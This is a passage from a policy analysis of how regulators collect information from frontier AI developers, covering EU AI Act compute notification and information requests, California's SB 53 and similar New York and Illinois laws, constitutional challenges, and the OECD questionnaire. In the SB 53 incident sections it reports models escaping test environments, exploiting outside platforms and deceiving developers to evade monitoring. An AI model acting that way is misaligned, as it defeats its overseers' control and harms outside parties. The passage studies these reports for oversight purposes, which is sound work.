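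Suppose a developer decides on 1 March to train a model on 8,000 H100 chips for 60 days, starting on 1 April. At the chip speed and 50 percent utilisation that the Commission uses in its examples, the run will take about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer knows this on 1 March, so its notification is due by 15 March, before training starts. If the duty began only when the run passed 10^25 FLOP, about 29 days in, the notification would be due in mid-May, with roughly two weeks of training left.

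Under the American proposal, the developer in the previous section that decided on 20 April to carry out a training run could wait until 15 July to tell BIS. But if it meant to release the model in Europe, it would have to notify the Commission by 4 May.

The notification is short. The provider gives its compute estimate to two significant figures and describes how it made the estimate. BIS, by contrast, intended to follow up each notification with detailed questions.

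A provider can dispute the classification in the same filing by arguing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. It should support this with actual or forecast benchmark results, and the European Commission strongly advises it to add details such as the architecture, the number of parameters and the training techniques. A company that contests its classification may therefore reveal far more than one that accepts it. The provider cannot avoid the classification by citing its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses the risks they address. The extra duties continue to apply until the Commission accepts the provider's argument. If a provider never notifies the Commission, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the company.

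### What counts as training compute

The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines add detail to the Act's cumulative count, which generally covers all compute that contributes to the model's abilities. Developers count the compute used to generate synthetic data only if the data is private. If they generate 100 samples of such data and train on the best 10, they count the compute for all 100. They also count the compute used to train any other model whose weights they merge into the new one.

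Developers do not have to count compute used for safety tests, failed synthetic-data experiments, or exploratory research that improves the model only through what staff learn from it. Excluding safety tests is sensible because a company could otherwise lower its compute total by testing less.

The exclusion for distillation is harder to defend. In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, and developers need not count the compute that trained the larger model. A company could train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, keep it for research, distil it into a smaller model whose countable compute is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and release the smaller model without notifying the Commission of either. The Commission could still designate the smaller model, but would have to learn of it some other way.

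Providers may use any estimation method as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30 percent. In the example above, if the estimate is 2.1 × 10^25, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.5 × 10^25 to 2.7 × 10^25, so the second significant figure means little. Such reports would be accurate enough to show the industry's training compute growing several-fold a year, but would be a poor basis for ranking two rivals. Providers must also document their assumptions, which would help the Commission correct for differences in method.

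Because of the margin of error, a company whose honest estimate is 8 × 10^24 operations need not notify the Commission, even though the true figure could be 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The Commission expects developers this close to the threshold to monitor their actual compute use during training and afterwards, and to notify it once they know that the total will pass 10^25. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, which avoids the ambiguity in BIS's cluster threshold.

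If the original developer keeps training a model after release, the Commission treats the result as the same model. A different company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself only if the change is significant, which under the guidelines means that the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the original had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version has it too, and the second company must send its own notification.

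Many companies that modify a model will not know how much compute its developer used to train it. If they cannot estimate the figure either, their limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. If the original model was trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a company that knows this can use up to 2 × 10^25 FLOP on changes before it becomes a provider, six times as much as a company that neither knows the figure nor can estimate it. Developers that publish their training compute therefore reduce their customers' legal risk.

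The one-third rule also leaves a gap just below the threshold. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it using 2 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 exceeds the threshold, but the modification used only 22 percent as much compute as the original. On compute alone, neither company has to notify the Commission. The Commission expects few modifications to reach a third at present, so this gap may matter more than the rule as companies spend more on adapting open models.

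### Documentation, information requests and fines

The duty to keep technical documentation applies at a much lower compute threshold than the duty to notify. The Commission generally considers a model general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Its consultation draft had suggested 10^22 (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). The Commission raised the figure because the first proposal was based partly on small models from universities and non-profit groups, and it did not consider these typical of the models the Act should cover.

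Providers must keep the documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. Open-source models are exempt unless they have systemic risk. The Commission therefore has the legal authority to obtain compute figures for many models below the notification threshold, but it has to know which providers to ask.

The European Commission can request information beyond the documentation under Article 91 of the AI Act. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false answer. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. A lawyer may answer for the company, but the company remains responsible for any errors.

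The information must be necessary to assess whether the provider complies with the AI Act, or to support the scientific panel's work. This ties the power to request information more closely to compliance than section 705 of the Defense Production Act does. The European wording still allows broad questions about safety, because the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce those models' risks.

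The fines are also much heavier than the Defense Production Act's maximum of $10,000. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to answer, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Before fining a company, the Commission must present its preliminary findings and give the company a chance to be heard. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

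The duties applied to providers for a year before the Commission could enforce them. A company that on 2 August 2025 was already training or planning a systemic-risk model for later release in Europe was expected to notify the Commission within two weeks. Providers of models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Confidentiality and its limits

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to keep the information it obtains confidential. According to the guidelines, this duty applies to supervision and monitoring as well as formal investigations, and it protects intellectual property, confidential business information, trade secrets, and public safety and security.

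The Commission can use the answers in enforcement, so a company that truthfully reports weak protection of its model weights gives it evidence for a fine. The Act has no general safe harbour of the kind that Kolt and colleagues proposed. It relies instead on the threat of fines for false answers, which will be effective only if the Commission can detect false answers.

People outside the AI Office may also see the information. National authorities can ask the office to request documentation on their behalf, and the Commission can request information that the scientific panel needs. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

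The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. An entry for a model still in training would reveal to competitors that its developer was planning a run above 10^25 FLOP. The Act makes the list subject to trade secret protection, so the Commission has grounds to withhold such an entry until the model is released, when the information has lost most of its commercial value.

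### The Code of Practice

Companies can choose how to prove that they comply. The main voluntary tool is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for providers of systemic-risk models. The legal duties apply whether or not a company signs the code.

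A company that signs the safety and security chapter of the voluntary code sends the AI Office its framework for managing severe risks and, before releasing a model, a report on that model's risks and safeguards. Officials therefore learn more from these documents than from the compulsory notification, which only has to state the amount of training compute and how it was calculated.

Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter in 2025, and Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. A company that opts out of a chapter must prove in another way that it complies with the corresponding duties.

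Non-signatories must report their own measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. The European Commission warns that they may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. The Commission concentrates on checking whether signatories follow the Code, and it takes their commitments into account when setting fines. It also promised that, during the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

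These terms encourage companies to sign the Code but do not require it. A company that refuses must still explain how it complies, so it saves little paperwork, and it gives up a predictable standard in return for freedom to choose its methods. The large number of leading developers who have signed is therefore weak evidence that they would supply the same information if no law backed the Code. The arrangement is also temporary. Once European standards bodies have agreed on formal technical standards, companies that follow them will be legally presumed to comply, which is not the case for companies that follow the Code.

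### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, an analysis by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which is too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

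Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had sent questions about safety and security to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. She did not name the companies. Some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months.

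The Commission sent a second group of questions, about copyright, to more than 30 companies. Providers must publish a summary of the data they used for training, and Virkkunen said that the Commission had contacted those that had not published one or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv noted that many companies had supplied only brief information or none. This is the clearest evidence so far of how companies behaved in the year without fines, because the duty had been law since August 2025 and the Commission was still pursuing dozens of them a year later. Compliance with compute notifications may have been better or worse, since outsiders can't check those the way they can check whether a company has published a training summary.

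It is not obvious whether providers must answer the requests. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for certain AI systems as opposed to models, companies need not answer a "simple" request, though the Commission can fine them for a false reply. Article 91 makes no such distinction for general-purpose models and requires the provider to supply what the Commission asks for. Euractiv also describes an answer as legally required, but adds that if a provider does not respond, the Commission can send a second request, and that the fine comes after that. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request and does not mention a second one. Euractiv's account is consistent with this if the second request is optional for the Commission.

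The requests followed several security incidents at leading AI laboratories. In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission was also building secure test environments, in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI. These would let it compare a company's account of a model with how the model behaves, but not confirm how much compute the company had used to train it.

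Arab48 reported that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. It describes the replies as being about safety and security, whereas Euractiv and Mondaq link the figure of 30 to copyright. The difference may arise because the requests, as Mätzler describes them, combined general questions with additional ones for providers of systemic-risk models. The Commission had not published the companies' names, and a request does not in itself establish a breach.

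In December, Mätzler inferred from the questions that the AI Office expected providers to have classified their models, drafted their documentation, appointed a European representative and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. The AI Office had also opened a whistleblower channel, which could help it detect misleading answers. The Future of Life Institute had wanted a similar channel at BIS.

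### Objections and replies

Some critics object to the work involved. HackerNoon's *EU doubles down on AI red tape*, an opinion piece, mocks the guidelines as "a rulebook for the rulebook" and complains that few people outside the largest AI companies understand training compute. The Commission replies that a single number is easier to check than a long list of capabilities, and that most developers can estimate it without difficulty. This is convincing for notification, because any developer that reaches 10^25 FLOP has to budget for chips. A small firm just above 10^23 FLOP has a stronger complaint, since it may need legal advice to learn whether it must keep technical documentation. But most businesses that use AI do not train models on that scale, and the one-third rule exempts almost all of those that adapt someone else's model.

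Duplicate filing is a more practical problem for the largest developers. A company may describe the same security measures in its technical documentation, its report under the Code and its answer to an information request. It may then have to describe them again for American states whose laws copy parts of the European design. Within the EU, the Commission has reduced the overlap by routing national authorities' requests for documentation through the AI Office and by sparing some companies it was already talking to. Other governments could accept the same documents, but they would first have to agree on definitions. For example, an estimate of training compute that has a 30 percent margin and leaves out distillation is of little use to a regulator that counts compute differently.

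A leak of a company's answers to the August questions could do far more harm than a leak of its notification. A rival would learn from the notification roughly how large a model is going to be, but a thief could learn from the answers how the company guards its weights and where the protection is weak. Article 78 restrains officials but cannot stop the espionage that Sastry and colleagues warned of. The Commission could reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive security documents at the company's premises and keeping only its conclusions, though it would then have less material to consult in a later dispute.

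The last objection is that the threshold catches too many models. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP, with another 126 possibly above it. Those figures concern the documentation duty. For notification, the relevant figure is the earlier estimate of around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can handle that many filings. The number will rise, however, because at the growth rate given earlier, a threshold set at the frontier is only a tenth of frontier training compute after about a year and a half.

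The Act requires the Commission to raise the threshold when necessary. Until it does, individual companies can argue that their models are no longer among the most advanced. The Commission has said that this standard will change as capabilities increase and that it will consider how far a model exceeds 10^25, so the argument should become easier for models only slightly above it.

Covering too many models is a bigger problem in Europe than it would have been under BIS's rule, because companies whose models pass 10^25 FLOP must test them, reduce their risks and secure them, as well as notify the Commission. The Commission could raise the threshold to spare companies that expense, but it would then lose early notice of models between the old and new thresholds. Separate thresholds for notification and the other duties would avoid this trade-off, but the Act currently uses one threshold for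 both.

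## State reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to publish how they manage the worst risks of their models and to report serious accidents to the state. California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026 and has no expiry date. It is usually called SB 53, after the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and the other two states followed its design. A state legislature can impose such duties directly, so California did not have to stretch an older power to survey industry, as BIS did.

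### Which companies SB 53 covers

SB 53 uses the same threshold that BIS proposed, 10^26 operations. Unlike the BIS proposal, it specifies that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The hypothetical model in the first section, which passes 10^26 only if its reinforcement learning counts, is therefore a frontier model in California.

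A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much compute, so the law can apply before the model is finished. A company that adapts someone else's released model appears to fall outside the law, because the definition counts only the compute the company itself has used or intends to use.

Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue is easy to check, but it's a poor guide to how large a model a company can train. A start-up could raise $2 billion from investors, spend much of it on one very large model and earn $100 million a year. It would have to publish a short report and disclose serious incidents, but it wouldn't have to assess catastrophic risks.

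| What the company provides | Who must provide it | Recipient | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| A framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large developers | The public | Reviewed yearly, with material changes published within 30 days |
| Basic facts about a new model | All frontier developers | The public | By the day of release |
| Summaries of the model's risk assessments | Large developers | The public | By the day of release |
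| Summaries of risk assessments from internal use | Large developers | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
| A critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| An incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |

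The Office of Emergency Services is California's disaster agency. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

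A large developer explains in its framework how it decides that a model has become dangerous, how it responds, how it uses outside assessors and how it secures unreleased weights. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee observed that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures. But the company must follow whatever it publishes, which gives its lawyers a reason to promise little. A developer that commits to outside testing before every release breaks the law if it skips a test. It has little risk of breaking the law if it commits only to "consider" outside testing.

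Penalties under SB 53 depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that maximum is 0.005 percent of revenue, whereas the European maximum for a false answer would be 3 percent. Several violations could add up to more, but SB 53 has no rule for counting them. The penalties apply only to large developers, so the start-up in the example must report an incident within 15 days but faces no fine under SB 53 if it doesn't.

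### No compute figure and no notice of a training run

SB 53 requires a developer releasing a new model to publish the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also publish the results of their risk assessments, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and the other steps they took under the framework. The law does not require a developer to tell the state how much compute it used or that it is about to train a model. A reader who knows that a company published this information because of SB 53 can infer that the model took more than 10^26 operations to train, but not how many more.

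The summaries of risk from internal use come closest to advance notice, because they can cover unreleased models. Suppose a large developer begins a training run on 1 February, finishes on 30 April and lets its own engineers use the model from May. If it files at the end of each quarter, the Office of Emergency Services could first read about the model at the end of June, five months after training began. The summary need not mention the model's size. If the developer planned to sell the model in Europe, it would probably have had to notify the European Commission before training began.

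The delay could be longer, because a company may set a different schedule if it is reasonable and the company tells the office in writing. The company also only has to send summaries of the assessments it makes. Its framework must describe how it assesses risk from internal use, but the company decides how often to make those assessments.

Because developers don't report compute, California has no official list of the companies its law covers and no figures to compile one from. If a company wrongly concluded that its model was just below the threshold, the attorney general would have to learn of the mistake from an outside estimate, a cloud provider or an employee.

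The Legislature anticipated part of this problem. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify that it applies. Unlike the European Commission, the department cannot change the threshold itself, so the Legislature would have to pass any change.

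The law probably omits compute because it made existing industry practice compulsory. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state proposals failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. SB 53's findings say that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Developers often left out their training compute, as Sastry and colleagues had pointed out.

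There is also a case for the omission, because a forecast of next year's training runs is less useful to an emergency agency than to a national government preparing its cyber defences. The agency can also learn more about danger from a risk assessment than from the number of operations used in training. But it needs to know which companies should be sending it assessments, and it could learn this if each company sent a one-line notice when it started a run above the threshold, which would take almost no effort.

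### How California protects what companies file

SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use of models, and reports from employees from the California Public Records Act, the state counterpart to the federal FOIA. This gives companies more certainty than FOIA's Exemption 4 does. The Legislature justified the exemption on public safety grounds, saying that disclosure could endanger people or compromise the response to an incident.

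The law gives extra protection to the summaries of internal use. The office must guard them against unauthorised access and limit access to staff with a specific need to know. It may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. The clause permitting this sharing does not mention the summaries of internal use.

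The state exemption does not prevent someone from requesting an incident report under FOIA once a federal agency holds a copy. The agency could probably withhold the trade secrets under the test in *Argus Leader*, but a plain account of what went wrong may not count as commercial information.

SB 53 has no use limitation or general safe harbour, so the attorney general can use a company's incident report as evidence that the company broke its own framework. The law does excuse false statements about risk made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, which protects companies whose assessments later turn out to be wrong.

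A developer may redact its published documents as needed to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting, and keep the full version for five years. It does not have to send the full version to the state, so no official routinely checks whether a redaction protects a trade secret or only hides embarrassing information.

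The public will see the confidential reports only in summary. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an aggregated, anonymized account each year of the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for reports from employees. Anonymity will be hard to preserve in an industry with so few companies. If the office reports two incidents in a year and newspapers covered one of them, many readers will know which company was responsible for it. The office can protect the companies by publishing less detail, but outside researchers would then learn less.

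### What counts as an incident

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

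SB 53 does not require a developer to report the theft of a model's weights when nobody has yet been harmed, even if a foreign intelligence service has copied the most capable model in the world. A government would want to know about such a theft before it injures someone, because a warning is much less useful afterward.

The definitions also fit recent accidents badly. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), an announcement of 18 November, refers to dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If a model breaks into another company's database, injures nobody and causes far less than $1 billion in damage, the incident can meet only the fourth definition, and only if the model deceived its developer. A model that found an unguarded route to the internet may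 not have deceived anyone. Even if it had, the developer would have to judge whether the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it has an interest in concluding that it did not.

A broader definition would cover many trivial events, and an office with few specialists could miss a serious report among them. California could limit the number of trivial reports by listing a few specific events, such as any theft of weights and any unauthorised entry by a model into an outsider's system. Developers could recognise both without judging how bad the consequences might have been.

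### The first year

The first official account of incident reports is not due until January 2027, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, which hosts the state's reporting portal, does not give the number of filings. The account does not have to cover the summaries of internal use, so unless Cal OES volunteers the information, the public will not learn how many companies filed summaries, how often, or whether any missed a deadline.

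*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls California's law a critical first step towards better evidence about AI risks. It says that the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also describes choices California still faced, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. John Bailey also defends the basic approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, arguing that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

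Supporters and critics disagree most about verification. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe a system that trusts companies to design their own safeguards and empowers government to check their claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to check companies' claims and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of SB 53 supports the critics. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, but the law does not empower it to inspect a company, test a model or order an audit.

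California's new whistleblower protections are stronger than this criticism implies. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An employee who wins can recover lawyers' fees. But these rules cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who runs the chips and knows the true compute total would have to rely on the state's older, general whistleblower law.

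Little is public about staffing. Michael Chen, a contributor to the Carnegie report, has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, so it has hired at least one specialist. Another contributor, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic, which shows how far the state and the companies it oversees draw on the same small group of experts. On 17 November 2026, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI laws and was still recruiting lawyers for it. Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) describes it as apparently the first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI, which suggests that California went through SB 53's first year without one.

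Legal 500 reports that a few state attorneys general have sued, or are considering suing, over AI agents that broke into other companies' websites, generally relying on older consumer protection laws. Such a suit can punish a company after the incident, but it does not require the company to report the incident to the emergency agency within 15 days.

On 18 September 2026, two years after vetoing a tougher bill, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). He had already said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", a remark that Americans for Responsible Innovation quote against it. The resulting recommendations, published in November, call for safety standards set by the state, wider incident reporting, a power to order a dangerous model shut down, and independent testing throughout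 training, development and deployment. Testing during training would require someone outside the company to know that a training run was under way, which the Governor does not mention in the announcement.

Moses (2026), in the LessWrong forum post *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, explains that new California laws usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to speed them up. Governor Newsom has signed two laws that regulate and accredit AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one.

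### Where New York and Illinois differ

The three state laws have nearly identical definitions and requirements, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, so a developer can prepare most of its documents once.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main addition to California's requirements is that large developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, by filing a statement that identifies them. This will give New York a list of companies, which California lacks, but registration does not reveal the size or date of training runs. Companies must also report incidents within 72 hours, instead of California's 15 days, and the maximum fine is higher, at $3 million for repeated violations. The law does not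 protect whistleblowers.

The choice of a financial regulator may help the states share reports. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel. Other states that need a developer's account of a security failure could then receive it without each building its own store of confidential information. But the platform would be the kind of central target that Sastry and colleagues warned about.

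Illinois's law, SB 315, requires large developers to have an independent auditor check their compliance every year from 2028, according to *United States*, Tam's summary for businesses. Advocates had sought the same requirement in California and New York without success. Audits are the most direct answer to the complaint that nobody checks whether companies do what they publish, and a company that has to satisfy an auditor in Illinois will find it harder to neglect the same commitments in California. However, a favourable audit will mean little if the company's framework is vague.

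Illinois's whistleblower rules include an anonymous internal channel, monthly updates to the employee, quarterly summaries for directors and access to a state hotline. California's SB 53 already contains all four, so Illinois differs from New York on these points but not from California. However, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, also lists these provisions as making Illinois's rules stronger than California's.

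### Trade secrets and the Takings Clause

Companies have two constitutional arguments against compulsory disclosure, whether to a state or the federal government. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets.

Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data to register its pesticides for sale. It objected when Congress let the agency publish some of the data and use them to assess competitors' products. The Court's decision depended on what the law had promised when the company filed the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as trade secrets. Monsanto could reasonably rely on that guarantee, so the government would owe compensation if it broke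 the guarantee and destroyed the data's value. Monsanto had no such claim for data it filed after 1978, because it knew the new terms and accepted them in return for permission to sell. Even for the earlier data, Monsanto could claim compensation but could not stop the disclosure.

California could argue from this that a developer accepts its disclosure rules by selling a model in the state. The developer has a good reply in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisin growers. The Court held that the ordinary freedom to sell produce, unlike a licence to sell dangerous chemicals, is not a special benefit that the government can trade for property. California does not license AI models, so selling one there may be closer to selling produce than to selling a pesticide.

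xAI is testing the takings argument against a different California law. AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI offered to the public to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover the data's sources and types, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*. It argued that the law would destroy its trade secrets, force it to speak and leave it unsure what terms such as "dataset" mean.

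On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He accepted that xAI had the right to sue, partly because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. He also accepted that a training dataset could be a trade secret. But he found xAI's claims too general and hypothetical, without specific evidence of a secret that the law would expose, according to AI Law Wiki's *xAI v Bonta California AI Transparency Ruling 2026* (2026). A company that identified one valuable dataset and showed that its rivals did not know about it could bring a much stronger case. LawAI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have complied with the law by publishing their summaries.

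SB 53 is less exposed to this argument because it lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish, whereas AB 2013 has no comparable exception. Confidential filing weakens the argument further. A secret that only a few officials have read keeps its commercial value, so a company can hardly claim that the filing itself destroyed its property. But the company can rely on the promise of confidentiality, as in Monsanto's case, so if a later legislature published old reports or let competitors benefit from them, the state might have to compensate the company. A state that wants to share reports should therefore say so before companies file them, as California did for incident reports.

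### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects companies from some orders to speak as well as from censorship. According to LawAI, a law that requires a company to publish information about its products regulates the company's speech, and the outcome of a legal challenge can depend on how strictly the court examines the law.

The most lenient standard comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising. Under it, a state can require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome. For other regulations of commercial speech, the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest. If the speech is not commercial, the state usually has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest,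 and few laws meet that standard.

In a passage of his ruling reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, Judge Bernal concluded that AB 2013 probably compels only commercial speech, because it gives people information they need to choose between models. But according to Lawfare, an online magazine on law and security, he applied a more searching review than courts have traditionally given to regulatory disclosure. He also warned that xAI could have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" as the case develops.

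xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026), a brief that outside supporters of the law filed in July, urges the court to treat the summaries as commercial speech and apply the *Zauderer* standard. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, expected a decision before the end of the year. The law stays in force during the appeal. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports legal experts' fear that a broad ruling for the company, now called SpaceXAI, could undo other transparency laws as well.

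Confidential filing helps the state less here than it does against the takings argument. A company that reports only to an agency does not have to deliver the government's message to its customers, which removes one common objection. But in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not require online businesses to write reports on how their services might expose children to harmful content. The law kept those reports confidential but required businesses to give them to the attorney general on request. The court objected that the state was making companies give opinions on a contested subject and using them to judge which content was harmful.

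Like those reports, SB 53's risk assessments require a developer to predict harm, not just state facts. But the harms are mass casualties and large-scale destruction rather than exposure to disfavoured content, and the company chooses its own method of assessment. These differences are good grounds for a different result, though a court would still have to accept them.

A state's record of protecting confidential information could also affect how courts view a reporting law. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), brought by the group that later objected to the BIS rule, the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities confidentially report the names of their major donors. State officials had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the confidential forms online and had seldom used such forms to begin investigations. The case concerned freedom of association,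 so it does not apply directly to developers. Still, a court would probably be more receptive to a reporting duty if the agency could show that it reads the reports and keeps them secure.

A compute figure filed in confidence would be easier to defend under the First Amendment than anything SB 53 now requires large developers to say about risk. The figure is a number the company already has, and it expresses no opinion. If a court struck down the requirements for published frameworks or risk summaries, the rest of SB 53 could survive, because the Legislature provided that the other parts should stand if one is invalidated. California could then keep collecting incident reports, which are mostly statements of fact.

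## Voluntary public reports by AI developers

Several leading developers published safety frameworks before California required them to. Two schemes that no law requires show what else developers are willing to disclose. One is a questionnaire run since February 2025 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The other is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other American universities.

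Three measures help to judge the quality of such reports. Participation is the share of the relevant companies that respond, completeness is the share of the questions they answer with real information, and accuracy is whether the answers are true. If every developer returned a form full of vague statements, participation would be perfect, but completeness would be very poor and few answers could be tested for accuracy.

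### The G7 questionnaire

In December 2023 the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large advanced economies, adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code came out of talks that began at the group's Hiroshima summit. It lists 11 actions, such as reducing risks and reporting publicly. The G7 then asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether companies followed the code.

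The OECD's first questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, on risk evaluation, security, transparency, governance, labelling of AI-generated content, safety research and benefits to society. No section was about training compute or upcoming training runs. Companies could choose how much to write and whether to describe one model or the whole organisation.

The OECD publishes every answer in full, which limits what it can ask for, and it tells organisations to leave out confidential and proprietary information. A company that regards the size of its next training run as a trade secret therefore could not report it here.

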